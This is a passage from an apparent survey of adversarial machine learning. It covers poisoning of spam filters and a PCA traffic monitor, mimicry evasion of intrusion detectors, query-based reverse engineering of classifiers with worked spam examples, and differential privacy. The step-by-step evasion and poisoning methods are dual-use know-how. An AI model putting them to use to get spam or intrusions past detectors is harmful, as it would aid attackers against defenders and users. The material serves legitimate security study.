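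The attacker rarely knows the whole message in advance, so the experiments varied how much of it the attacker could guess. In training sets of about 1,000 messages with 1% contamination, Barreno and colleagues found these outcomes for the targeted emails:

| Share of the target's tokens guessed | Labelled legitimate | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
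| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |

An attacker who guesses a third of the words in a message can usually keep the filter from labeling it legitimate, but must guess many more to send it to the spam folder. This matters for the rigged bid because a customer who checks the unsure folder would still find the offer.

Results for larger training sets vary with the details of the experiment. In a 2008 experiment with 5,000 clean messages and 100 attack emails, where the attacker guessed each token of the target with a probability of one half, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues averaged results over 200 random targets, again with half the tokens guessed and 5,000 messages, and judged the effect comparable to that of the Usenet dictionary attack. In Nelson's dissertation, which used a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails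 were enough to make the filter misclassify the target more than 90% of the time. That result also came from 200 trials, with 20 target emails in each of ten rounds of cross-validation.

Nelson attributes the increase to two changes. The attacker now knew exactly half of the tokens in every target, whereas the share had previously varied by chance between messages, and every target had more than 100 tokens. An attacker has few words to work with in a short message, so the higher figure probably applies to long documents such as bids and the lower one to everyday mail.

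The attack also has a side effect that works slightly against it, because each attack email raises the total number of spam messages and so makes words outside the attack look a little less typical of spam. In the example of 10,000 messages, the spam score of a word found in 2,000 legitimate and 500 spam messages drops from 0.200 to 0.197 if the 100 attack emails leave it out. The scores of the guessed words rise far more, so the attack works even when the attacker fails to guess most of the message. Nelson and colleagues proposed dropping any training email that makes the filter noticeably worse, which stopped the dictionary attacks but few of the focused ones.

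### Spam that passes for ordinary mail

Nelson also tested an attack that doesn't assume every attack email will be labelled as spam. In this pseudospam attack, the spammer copies the text of ordinary messages and sends it with the headers that later spam will carry. Because these emails contain no sales pitch, some users may leave them among their legitimate mail. The filter then learns to treat the headers as evidence of legitimate mail, which makes the later spam look more legitimate to it.

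This is an attack on integrity. It raised the share of the spammer's later messages that escaped the spam label from about 10% to more than 80% once pseudospam made up 1% of the training set. Nelson considered the scenario less compelling than the other two because it relies on users to mislabel the messages. But even when users correctly labelled the same emails as spam, training on them raised the share of ordinary spam that the filter labelled legitimate or unsure to nearly 15%.

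Some spammers may have tried methods like these. Nelson reproduces emails that colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, which advertise nothing and consist largely of strings of unusual words, such as "brocade crown bethought chimney". A filter trained on them would probably treat those words as evidence of spam. The emails could also have been attempts to get past a filter, and Nelson did not see enough of them to poison a large commercial service.

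### Poisoning a traffic monitor

The Berkeley group's other main target was a detector that Lakhina, Crovella and Diot had proposed in 2004 for finding unusual surges in the traffic of a large network. It differs from SpamBayes in most ways that matter to an attacker. It has only 54 features, one for the volume of traffic on each link, and each can take any value up to the link's capacity. No one labels its training data, so the attacker does not have to consider how a person would label the planted traffic. But the attacker cannot insert whole training examples, as a spammer can, and can only add to the traffic other people are already sending.

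The detector relies on principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Every five minutes it records the volume on all the links as a list of numbers, x. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so nearly all the normal variation lies along a few directions. On Abilene, the research network that supplied the data, four were enough. The detector treats variation along these directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much is left over:

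$$\big\lVert (I-\Pi)(x-c)\big\rVert^2>Q$$

Here c is the average of the training data, Π keeps the part of x − c that lies along the normal directions, I − Π keeps the remainder, and Q is the alarm threshold.

The attacker wants to launch a denial-of-service attack, flooding a victim with traffic, without raising an alarm. The flood enters the network at one point, leaves it at another, and adds the same volume to every link on the way. If r is a vector with a 1 for each link on the route and a 0 for every other link, a flood of size δ changes x by δr. The alarm depends on the part of δr outside the normal directions. If r lay entirely along a normal direction, the flood would be undetectable at any size.

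To bring r closer to the normal directions, the attacker sends extra traffic, which the Berkeley group called chaff, along the same route during the training week. Principal component analysis finds directions of large variation, so the chaff should fluctuate as much as possible. Suppose a link carries volumes of 8 and 12 in two intervals, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 4. Adding two units to the second interval makes the volumes 8 and 14 and raises the variance to 9, while adding them to the first makes the volumes 10 and 12 and lowers the variance to 1. Both additions raise the mean by 10%, but only the one that increases the variance helps the attacker.

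Such timing requires information, and the group compared attackers who had different amounts of it:

- An uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times.
- A locally informed attacker sees the traffic on the link where the chaff enters and adds chaff only when that traffic is above average, with more chaff for higher peaks.
- A globally informed attacker sees all links, knows their future traffic and can add chaff anywhere, which no real attacker could do. This case shows how far the method could go.

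*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) gave the first results, and *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) followed with a fuller study and a more robust detector. In the experiments Nelson describes, the detector was trained on one week of traffic from August 2004 and tested on simulated floods in the next. The test simulated a flood on each of the 144 routes between the network's 12 nodes in each of the week's 2,016 five-minute intervals, about 290,000 floods in total.

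Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. It missed 28% when a locally informed attacker added enough chaff to raise the mean traffic on the affected links by 10%, and 38% when an attacker with global information added the same amount. Complete knowledge of the network helped surprisingly little, so an attacker who controls a single entry point can achieve most of the method's effect. Nelson had picked weeks on which the unpoisoned detector missed few floods, so the attacks started from a strong detector.

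Moving the alarm threshold does not solve the problem, because a lower threshold catches more floods but also raises more false alarms. When the chaff raised mean traffic by 20%, the detector's average performance across the routes was little better than random guessing at any threshold. Rubinstein and colleagues found in 2008 that using more principal components did not help either.

### Retraining as a weakness

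A 10% increase in a single week might attract attention, but the attacker can spread it over several weeks because the detector retrains weekly to keep up with changes in normal traffic. The Berkeley group called this the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale of a frog that does not notice the water slowly heating. In the first week, the attacker adds very little chaff. The detector flags nothing, so the chaff enters the next training set and shifts the normal directions slightly toward the attacker's route. The next week's detector then tolerates a little more chaff, and the attacker sends a little more.

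In these experiments the operator removed everything the detector had flagged before retraining on the week's traffic. But the detector had itself trained on poisoned data, so it screened new traffic less accurately each week. In 2008, Rubinstein and colleagues reported that traffic growth of 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. Huang and colleagues compared schedules in which the chaff grew by between 1% and 15% a week. At 5% or 15%, evasion rose sharply within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to reach similar evasion rates but were harder to notice.

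The same feedback can occur in a spam filter. Many SpamBayes users retrained on the filter's own labels and corrected only the mistakes they noticed. Huang and colleagues point out that people are less likely to notice a good message in the spam folder than spam in the inbox. After a dictionary attack, some blocked legitimate messages would therefore enter the next training set as spam and further raise the spam scores of their words, without any new email from the attacker.

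A defender could instead keep all past data and let new examples count for less and less. Gradual poisoning then takes much more effort, but the system also adapts more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic or mail, which are the reason it retrains. In 2011, Huang and colleagues still regarded secure retraining as an open problem.

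## Exploratory attacks: probing and evading a trained classifier

An exploratory attack targets a trained classifier whose training the attacker cannot influence. Barreno and colleagues had defined these attacks by the mistakes they exploit, but in 2011 Huang and colleagues defined them as attacks that use techniques such as probing to discover information about the learner or its training data.

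Attackers often gather information about a model to exploit its mistakes. For example, a spammer who learns which words a filter trusts can write messages that get past it. But an attacker who already knows how a detector works can find its errors without sending it anything, and someone who probes a model to learn about the people in its training data doesn't need it to misclassify an input. Early research concentrated on getting harmful inputs past the trained model, an attack that later authors mostly call evasion.

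### Hiding an attack in normal behavior

Some of the first careful studies of evasion concerned detectors that monitor system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. Forrest and colleagues had proposed recording a program's calls during normal use and storing every sequence of six consecutive calls. The detector later monitors the program and counts the sequences that are not in its store. A hijacked mail program that edits a file, opens a network connection and starts a new process in quick succession would produce several such sequences.

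A detector that checks short, fixed-length windows of system calls cannot detect patterns longer than its window. For example, suppose a simplified detector stores pairs of calls, and normal use has included "open, read, close" and "read, write". It will accept "open, read, write" because both pairs are familiar, even though the three calls never occurred in that order. In *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) used this weakness against a detector called stide. They rewrote attacks on two system programs to achieve the same results with different calls, until the shortest unfamiliar sequence was longer than the detector's window.

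Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, independently developed a similar attack and named it. In a mimicry attack, an attacker who has taken control of a program imitates its normal behavior and inserts harmful system calls where the detector will accept them. If they fit nowhere, the attacker can pad them with calls that do nothing useful, such as opening a nonexistent file. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call can serve as padding. Most detectors also ignored the details of each call, so opening a library to read it looked the same as opening the password file to change it. Using these techniques, they altered an existing attack so that it still worked but pH, a detector of the type Forrest and colleagues had proposed, did not detect it.

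A mimicry attack requires no probing. Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker can study the detector's code and estimate its store of normal runs from other machines with the same operating system and configuration. This assumption is reasonable for widely used software, but less so for a detector trained on one organization's private data.

In the polymorphic blending attacks that Fogla and Lee described in 2006, the attacker encrypts hostile traffic so that its statistics match those of normal traffic. The email counterpart is the good-word attack, in which a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail. Wittel and Wu studied such attacks in 2004, and Lowd and Meek did so in 2005. A spammer can guess some good words, but the best ones depend on the particular filter, and finding them usually takes test messages.

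### Reverse engineering with yes-or-no queries

In 2005, Lowd and Meek framed a mathematical problem: how many test messages does a spammer need? Their attacker knows which features the classifier uses but not how it weighs them. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it lets through, and can submit any other input to see whether the classifier blocks it, as the watch seller did with test messages.

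The attacker also has a cost function. Let xᵃ be the ideal input, such as the most persuasive version of a sales pitch. A linear cost function adds up the changes from it:

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\lvert x_i-x^a_i\rvert,\qquad a_i>0$$

The number aᵢ measures how much changing feature i by one unit hurts the attacker. Removing a product's name from an advertisement would hurt the attacker more than removing most other words. If every aᵢ is 1, the cost function is uniform and equals the number of words the spammer adds or disguises.

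The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the cost of the cheapest input that classifier c lets through:

$$\mathrm{MAC}(c,a)=\min_{x:\,c(x)=0}a(x)$$

Lowd and Meek named the attacker's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A set of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a set of cost functions if some algorithm can always find a lowest-cost input that evades the classifier, using only polynomially many queries. "Polynomially many" means that the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features, the length of the classifier's description and the length of the two starting examples. A set is ACRE k-learnable if some algorithm can always find, within the same query limit, an evading input whose cost is at most k times the minimum.

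"Learnable" here describes the attacker's success, so a defender wants a classifier that is not ACRE learnable. ACRE learnability is a weaker requirement than learnability in the usual sense, because the attacker only has to find one good input, not reconstruct the whole classifier.

The difficulty of finding an optimal evasion depends on the cost function as well as the classifier. If all inputs have the same cost, the attacker needs no queries, because the harmless example they already have is optimal. If the classifier blocks all but two inputs and the attacker starts with the higher-cost one, finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exhaustive search.

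Lowd and Meek's main results concern linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add the products and block the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Naive Bayes filters belong to this class because taking logarithms turns their product of word frequencies into a sum. For continuous features, which can take any numerical value, linear classifiers are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under any linear cost function, so the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired by making more queries. For Boolean features, such as whether a word is present, the attacker is guaranteed only to get within a factor of 2 of the minimum cost, and only if the cost function is uniform.

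### A small example

Suppose a sales pitch scores +4 and the filter blocks anything above 0. The spammer can add "meeting" (−2), "thanks" (−1.5) and "Tuesday" (−0.5), at a cost of one unit each. Adding all three lowers the score to 0, so the message goes through. Leaving out any of them keeps the score above 0, so the minimal cost is 3.

The spammer sees only whether a message arrives. Seven of the eight ways to include or omit the three words in this pitch fail, so the spammer learns that every word is necessary but not which is strongest. To measure the weights, the spammer needs messages close to the threshold, where a small change alters the outcome.

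Lowd and Meek's algorithm for continuous features builds such messages. A spam filter with continuous features would multiply each word's weight by any number the spammer chose.

1. The spammer begins with the blocked pitch and adds one unit of each word in turn, testing each version. The scores are 2, 0.5 and 0, and only the last version arrives. Since "Tuesday" made the difference, it must count toward legitimate mail. The spammer takes its unknown weight as the unit of measurement.
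2. The spammer adjusts the amount of "Tuesday" until the message is right at the threshold. Here it already is, since any smaller amount gets the message blocked.
3. The spammer adds one more unit of "Tuesday". The message is now below the threshold by exactly one "Tuesday".
4. The spammer reduces the amount of "meeting" until the filter blocks the message again. This happens after a quarter of a unit, so "meeting" weighs four times as much as "Tuesday". After restoring it, the spammer does the same with "thanks". The filter blocks the message after a third of a unit, so "thanks" weighs three times as much.

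These ratios match the true weights of −2, −1.5 and −0.5. The spammer finds each amount by repeated halving, so every extra digit of precision takes only a few more queries. With a linear cost function, the lowest-cost strategy is to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Two units of "meeting" bring the score to 0 at a cost of 2, compared with 3 for one unit of each word.

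When words can only be present or absent, this method fails, and learning the weights can be very hard. Suppose one word has a weight of one half, while the other weights and the threshold are whole numbers. That word affects the outcome only in a message whose other words' weights add up exactly to the threshold. Finding such a message amounts to solving the subset sum problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Lowd and Meek used this argument to prove that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete.

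Their algorithm for Boolean features avoids the difficulty by not learning the weights. It starts from the legitimate example and counts each difference from the ideal pitch as one change. It then tries undoing single changes and replacing two changes with one new one, keeping any version that still gets past the classifier. It stops when no such step works.

Suppose the legitimate example differs from the pitch by eight weak words, "Tuesday" among them, each worth −0.5. Together they just cancel the pitch's +4, so the filter catches the message if the spammer drops any of them. Replacing two of them with "meeting" works and leaves seven changes. Replacing two more with "thanks" leaves six, with a score of −1.5. The spammer can then drop three weak words, and the search ends with "meeting", "thanks" and one weak word. Three changes is the minimum, and the spammer found it without knowing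 any of the weights.

The search can also stop too early. If it reaches three words worth −1.4 each, dropping one leaves the score at 1.2, and replacing two with a word worth −2 leaves it at 0.6. The filter blocks both versions, so the search stops, although two words worth −2 each would have been enough. However, the result never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. If an alternative needed fewer than half as many, its strongest change would have to outweigh the two weakest in the spammer's version combined, and the algorithm would have made that swap.

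### The attack on real spam filters

Lowd and Meek tried the Boolean algorithm on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages hand-labelled by their recipients. One used naive Bayes and the other a maximum entropy model, another kind of linear classifier. The filters had almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could use only words from one of three lists: 23,000 English dictionary words, the 1,000 most common words in the training mail, or 1,000 random words. The table gives the median results of 1,000 attempts for each combination, leaving out attempts that never got started.

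| Word list | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
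| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

The worst result had an adversarial cost 1.5 times the minimum, well within the guaranteed factor of 2. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because more of its weights were large, so a few well-chosen words had a big effect. A longer word list lowered the adversarial cost but required about ten times as many queries.

In 16.3% of the naive Bayes attempts and 27.6% of the maximum entropy attempts, the spammer never found a first word that changed the outcome. The simulation allowed changes only to the body of the message, and other features sometimes determined the classification. Lowd and Meek expected that a real spammer could overcome this by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

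They had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyze, not to save queries. In a separate paper on good-word attacks, they used the same mail to show how domain knowledge reduces the number of queries. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Vorobeychik and Li later generalized the theory beyond linear filters and showed that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier, an attacker can efficiently reverse engineer it.

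### Evasion without reverse engineering

In the continuous case, Lowd and Meek's attacker estimates all the weights and then uses them to choose a disguise. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that this estimation is unnecessary and extended the theory to every classifier whose blocked or permitted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

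With a linear classifier, the permitted and blocked regions are both convex. A detector that permits everything within a certain distance of a typical example has a convex permitted region, and so does a version of the traffic monitor from the poisoning experiments. The group called the task near-optimal evasion because the attacker no longer reverse engineers the classifier.

Their method for a convex blocked region uses the fact that, when costs are linear, the inputs an attacker can reach at a cost of C or less form a diamond-shaped body around the ideal input. With D features, this body has only 2D corners, and at each corner a single feature has been raised or lowered as far as C allows. If the classifier blocks all the corners, it must also block everything between them, because the blocked region is convex, so the minimal cost is higher than C. If a corner gets through, the minimal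 cost is at most C. The attacker can therefore close in on the minimum by testing the corners for successive values of C.

In the spammer's continuous example, adding one unit of each word gets the message past the filter at a cost of 3. Suppose the spammer also knows that nothing costing 1 or less works. The next cost to test is the geometric mean of the two bounds, about 1.73. Putting all of it into "meeting" leaves the score at 0.54, and the other corners do worse, so the minimum is above 1.73. At a cost of 2.28, "meeting" lowers the score to −0.56 and the message passes. At 1.99 the filter blocks every corner again. After three rounds, the spammer has a message that passes at a cost of 2.28 and knows that the minimum is above 1.99, so 2.28 is at most 15% above the minimum. The true minimum is 2. The spammer still does not know how "thanks" compares with "Tuesday".

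In general, if C⁺ and C⁻ are the initial lower and upper bounds on the minimal cost, getting within a factor of 1 + ε takes

$$L_\varepsilon=\left\lceil\log_2\frac{\log_2(C^-/C^+)}{\log_2(1+\varepsilon)}\right\rceil$$

rounds, each with at most 2D queries. Nelson and colleagues refined the search by testing one direction several times before checking the others. This reduced the number of queries from the order of L·D, which Lowd and Meek's method needs for linear classifiers, to the order of L + √L·D. For 1,000 features and nine rounds, leaving constant factors aside, the difference is between 9,000 queries and about 3,000. They also proved that no method can manage with fewer than D queries in the worst case, so there is limited room for improvement.

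The number of queries needed to reverse engineer an arbitrary convex region can grow exponentially with the number of features. Evasion is easier because the attacker doesn't need to learn most of the boundary. The attacker only needs to find one input that stays close to the intended attack and would evade every classifier consistent with the target classifier's answers so far.

Testing corners does not work when the permitted region is the convex one, because the region may touch the side of the diamond without reaching a corner. Nelson and colleagues adapted a randomized search for this case. For a given cost limit C, the attacker starts from the known harmless input and takes a random walk through the permitted region, using queries to stay inside it. If any visited point is within the limit, the attacker has a disguise. Otherwise the attacker cuts the region through the center of the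 visited points and discards the higher-cost side, which with high probability removes at least a third of the volume. If many such cuts produce no point within the limit, there is very probably none to find, and the attacker raises C. The search takes on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Costs that make evasion hard

The results change if the attacker measures cost differently. Under Euclidean cost, the ordinary straight-line distance, the inputs within a given budget form a round ball, which has no corners to test. A weak spot in a convex blocked region could lie in any direction. Nelson and colleagues proved that getting within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum then takes at least

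$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries in the worst case. With 50 features, that is about 1,000 queries to get within a factor of 2 and nearly 2 × 10¹⁸ to get within 10%. Similar exponential bounds hold for other distances that penalize one large change more than several small ones, at least when the attacker demands a close approximation. If the permitted region is convex, on the other hand, the random search handles these distances efficiently. Linear cost is the only one in the family for which Nelson and colleagues found efficient methods in both cases.

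These bounds give a defender only limited assurance. The defender does not choose the attacker's costs, and the natural cost for spam, the number of words changed, is linear. A particular filter may also be easy to evade even if the worst case is exponential.

### Where the theory misfits practice

Huang and colleagues, who had all worked on the query algorithms, listed several ways the theory differs from real attacks. The algorithms choose points in the classifier's feature space, but an attacker has to send real objects. For example, the corner search would require a spammer to test a message with minus 1.73 units of "Tuesday", which is impossible. Even when a point corresponds to a real email or program, that email or program can be difficult to construct. The classifier's feedback may also be noisy or incomplete, and the defender can limit or falsify it.

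A polynomial number of queries can still be impractical. The traffic monitor has 54 features and takes one measurement every five minutes, so 54⁵ queries would take more than 4,000 years. An attack on a filter with hundreds of thousands of words needs to use far fewer queries than there are features, so it can't guarantee near-optimal cost even against a linear classifier. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that sending many variants of the same message also makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer. All of these algorithms also assume that the classifier doesn't change during the attack. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns from a frequently retrained filter would still be useful the next day.

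In other respects, real attackers have an easier task than the theory assumes. They need only a disguise with an acceptable cost, not one that is provably close to the best, and they can stop as soon as they find it. The invented watch seller, for example, got through on the third misspelling. Huang and colleagues therefore thought it more relevant to ask how far an attacker can reduce the cost with a fixed number of queries.

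The same point weakens the bounds for Euclidean cost. An attacker who will accept a disguise with slightly more than √D times the minimum cost, or about seven times with 50 features, can go back to testing the 2D corners, which takes few queries. The bound of nearly 2 × 10¹⁸ queries applies only to attackers who want a disguise much closer to the minimum cost.

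## Integrity, availability and privacy violations, targeted and indiscriminate

The taxonomy's second axis, security violation, sorts attacks by the harm they do. Evading a filter and poisoning it are different methods, but both can put spam in the inbox. A filter with two classes can make only two kinds of error, but the categories on this axis still changed over time. The Berkeley group redefined availability between 2006 and 2010, and in 2011 it added privacy, which an attacker can violate without causing any error.

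### Two definitions of availability

The definition of an integrity violation, in which the learner accepts malicious inputs as normal, hardly changed. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues called availability attacks a broader class, in which the learner makes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. By 2010, Barreno and colleagues had defined them as attacks that cause denial of service, usually through false positives, so that legitimate users cannot get what the system is supposed to provide.

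Suppose an attacker corrupts a spam filter's training so that the filter lets through 90% of spam but still delivers all legitimate mail. Under the 2010 definition this is an integrity attack, because every error is a false negative. Under the 2006 definition it is also an availability attack, because a filter that misses that much spam is useless.

The focused attack, which blocks a rival's bid, is a clear example of a targeted availability attack in the 2010 framework. It does not fit the 2006 table's description of such attacks as making the system "unusable for one person or service", because a customer who misses a single bid still has a working filter. It isn't an integrity attack either, because no spam gets through.

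Huang and colleagues used both definitions in 2011. Their list of attack types repeats the 2006 wording, but the explanation just below it describes an availability violation as filtering benign inputs. They did not comment on the difference.

The 2010 definition is more useful for measurement because it assigns each kind of error to one violation, so the defender knows which error rate to watch. The 2006 definition is closer to the goal of some attackers, who want administrators to give up on the learner. The dictionary attack, for instance, violates availability, but a spammer may use it only to make the user switch off the filter so that spam gets through. Classifying an attack by its immediate errors can therefore hide its purpose.

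### How the terms differ from ordinary computer security

Computer security traditionally has three goals. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read information. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or programs without authorization. Availability means that authorized users can reach the system when they need it. The Berkeley group used the terms integrity and availability but tied them to what a classifier does. Its integrity goal, to keep attackers from reaching the system's assets, is closer to what security engineers call access control.

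An attack can therefore have a different label in the taxonomy than in ordinary security usage. The dictionary attack tampers with training data, which an engineer might call a loss of data integrity, but in the taxonomy it is an availability attack because it makes the filter block legitimate mail. Adding good words to a spam advertisement alters nothing that belongs to the defender, but in the taxonomy it is an integrity attack because the advertisement gets past the filter.

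The poisoned traffic monitor is the most confusing case to classify. The attacker plans a denial-of-service flood, which would harm availability in the ordinary sense. But Huang and colleagues classify the poisoning as an integrity attack because it makes the monitor miss the flood. In 2006 the group distinguished an attack on the learner from an intrusion into the computer system, and the taxonomy classifies only the attack on the learner, whatever the intruder does afterwards.

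### The nearly empty class

The only blank entry in the 2006 table of attacks is for exploratory, indiscriminate attacks on availability. The entry for the targeted version is "Find a set of points misclassified by the learner", which doesn't explain how those errors would deny anyone service. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues gave the same example for both, a flood of replies to forged mail, in which the filter makes no mistake. When they sorted published attacks into the eight classes, the only work they listed for these two was a study by Moore and colleagues of denial-of-service attacks on the internet in general.

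They explained the scarcity by arguing that attackers without control over training have easier ways to deny service. For instance, someone who wants to stop a company from receiving email can overload its mail server.

A second reason may be that a false positive requires a benign input, and an exploratory attacker normally controls only their own inputs. If the attacker writes a harmless message and the filter blocks it, nobody else loses anything. To hurt a legitimate user, the attacker has to alter that user's input. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that an attacker who knows where the learner draws the line between normal and malicious inputs could manipulate normal ones so that the learner misclassifies them. For example, someone who controls a mail server could insert spam words into a customer's order as it passes through, but they could also just delete the order.

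Another way is to make the system react against the victim. In an example from Barreno's dissertation, an attacker sends intrusions that seem to come from an innocent machine. The detector classifies all of them correctly, but the system then blocks the innocent machine because its rule is to block any machine that sends intrusions.

Barreno and colleagues also suggested that an attacker could exploit the time a learner needs to reach its decisions. Some spam filters analyze attached images, which takes much longer than reading text, so an attacker could send many images to slow the filter and delay or even block other mail. Here too the filter may classify every message correctly, but the attack exploits the learner itself. The word "usually" in the 2010 definition allows for this kind of attack, which has since become a practical concern for language models.

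### Why privacy needed its own category

As early as 2006, Barreno and colleagues listed attempts to make a learner report its internal state among the possible attacks, and warned that the learner's decision boundary could reveal confidential facts about the training data. But the security violation axis had no category for such leaks, and gathering information appeared only on the influence axis, as something exploratory attackers do.

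In 2010 they separated two reasons for extracting information from a learner. One is to attack it more effectively later, in which case the eventual harm is still a false negative or a false positive. The other is to obtain personal information, which is itself a harm. Barreno's dissertation gives the example of a hospital spam filter trained on staff email, which may therefore encode medical information.

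This could happen with the word scores of SpamBayes. A single legitimate message lowers a new word's score from 0.5 to 0.25. If an attacker can read the scores and finds 0.25 next to a patient's surname, at least one legitimate message must have contained that name. An attacker who sees only which messages arrive would have to estimate the score with test messages, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer estimated word weights.

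In 2011, Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third type of security violation, in which the attacker obtains information from the learner that compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. They called it "qualitatively different" from integrity and availability violations and discussed it separately. The addition increased the number of classes in the taxonomy from eight to twelve.

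Privacy fits the older scheme badly because false positives and false negatives measure the learner's errors, and a privacy attack can succeed without causing any. The game's cost function, C(x, f(x), y), compares the learner's decision on an input with that input's true label, so if the attacker learns about a patient from fifty correct decisions, the total cost is zero. The attack may also harm people who never use the filter but are mentioned in someone's training data.

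The amount of information leaked is not a satisfactory measure of harm either. Barreno and colleagues point out that an American social security number and an extended postal code both have nine digits. Each carries at most about 30 bits of information, but exposing the social security number does far more damage. In 2010 they left open whether anyone could develop a theory to measure how much leaked information matters to security.

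### Differential privacy

Huang and colleagues turned to differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, rather than assigning a value to each secret. Differential privacy limits how much anything the system releases can depend on a single record.

A mechanism M takes a database D and releases an answer, M(D), which can be a statistic or an entire trained classifier. The mechanism involves some randomness, so the same database can produce different answers. Two databases are neighbors if they differ in one row, such as one person's record. The mechanism achieves ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbors D₁ and D₂ and every possible answer t,

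$$\log\left(\frac{\Pr(M(D_1)=t)}{\Pr(M(D_2)=t)}\right)\le\varepsilon$$

The probabilities come from the randomness of the mechanism, not from uncertainty about the data. For continuous answers, the same condition applies to probability densities.

If ε is 0.1, the ratio can be at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, so changing one person's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. For example, an answer's probability could rise from 20% to at most about 22.1%. Since either database can be D₁, the probability can also fall by at most about 9.5%.

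Ordinary learners do not meet this condition for any ε. If a filter without randomness gives a surname a score of 0.25 with a certain email in its training data and 0.5 without it, the probability of a score of 0.25 is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the ratio is infinite.

The most common remedy is to add random noise to the answer. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the share of its 1,000 patients who have a certain illness. Changing one patient's record changes the share by at most 0.001, called the sensitivity. The hospital can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, so that the density of the published value at a distance d from the true share is proportional to e^(−d/b). If the true share shifts by 0.001, the logarithm of the density at any point changes by at most 0.001/b, so setting b to 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 keeps that change within ε = 0.1. The published share is then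 off by one percentage point on average. With 100,000 patients, the average error would be only a hundredth of a point, because each patient affects the share less.

Differential privacy protects a patient even against someone who knows all the other records. Such an attacker can calculate that the true share of patients with the disease is, say, 0.300 if the last patient is healthy and 0.301 if not. But any published answer is at most 1.105 times as likely in one case as in the other, so the attacker learns little about that patient from it. Huang and colleagues extend the argument to causative attacks, in which the attacker chooses all the other records. The protection still holds because the definition covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, including pairs the attacker has designed.

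The protection weakens if the attacker can collect many answers. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who queries the mechanism repeatedly and compares the results with simulations of each possible record. They argue that the attack fails if ε is small enough because sampling error hides the difference. In the hospital example, however, the average of 200 answers with fresh noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.001, as large as the difference the attacker is looking for. After 10,000 answers it would be about 0.00014, and the attacker could easily infer the patient's status. The hospital therefore has to limit the number of answers or publish only one.

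The guarantee also depends on what counts as a row. If each row is an email and 50 emails mention the same patient, the limit for that patient is 50 × 0.1, or 5, which allows a ratio of about 148. A private mechanism can still reveal facts about a group, such as how common an illness is in the hospital.

More noise gives more privacy but makes the answers less useful. Huang and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Dinur and Nissim on databases of n yes-or-no entries, where users can ask for the sum of any subset. If the noise in the answers grows more slowly than the square root of n, an attacker can reconstruct almost the entire database. Members of the Berkeley group also made a classifier private by adding Laplace noise to its weights, and proved that some combinations of privacy and accuracy are impossible for their type of classifier. They had suspected that randomness might also help against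 integrity and availability attacks, but in 2011 they knew of few positive results.

### Specificity as a spectrum

The third axis, specificity, applies to all three violations. A privacy attacker, for example, may want a particular patient's diagnosis or any patient's. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues called specificity a continuous spectrum, with a very general goal such as "any false negative" at the indiscriminate end.

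Many attacks fall between targeted and indiscriminate. Huang and colleagues call the poisoning of the traffic monitor targeted because it conceals floods along one chosen route, though it does so at any time of day. A builder could send spam full of construction terms so that a customer's filter blocks every competitor's bids. This would affect more messages than a focused attack on one bid, but far fewer than a dictionary attack.

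Targeted attacks are harder to notice than indiscriminate ones because they barely change the overall error rate. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 100 of 10,000 legitimate messages. If an attacker makes it block one more, such as a bid sent to a customer, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.01%, which is too small a change to look suspicious. The customer may not know that anyone sent the bid. If an indiscriminate attack makes the filter block 2,000 legitimate messages, users will complain.

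The Berkeley group's experiments with SpamBayes show the same difference. The group's defense drops training emails that worsen the filter's accuracy on small samples of other mail. It caught every dictionary attack email, but only 7% of the focused attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target email's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Barreno and colleagues attribute the difference to the samples, which may contain nothing similar to the target email.

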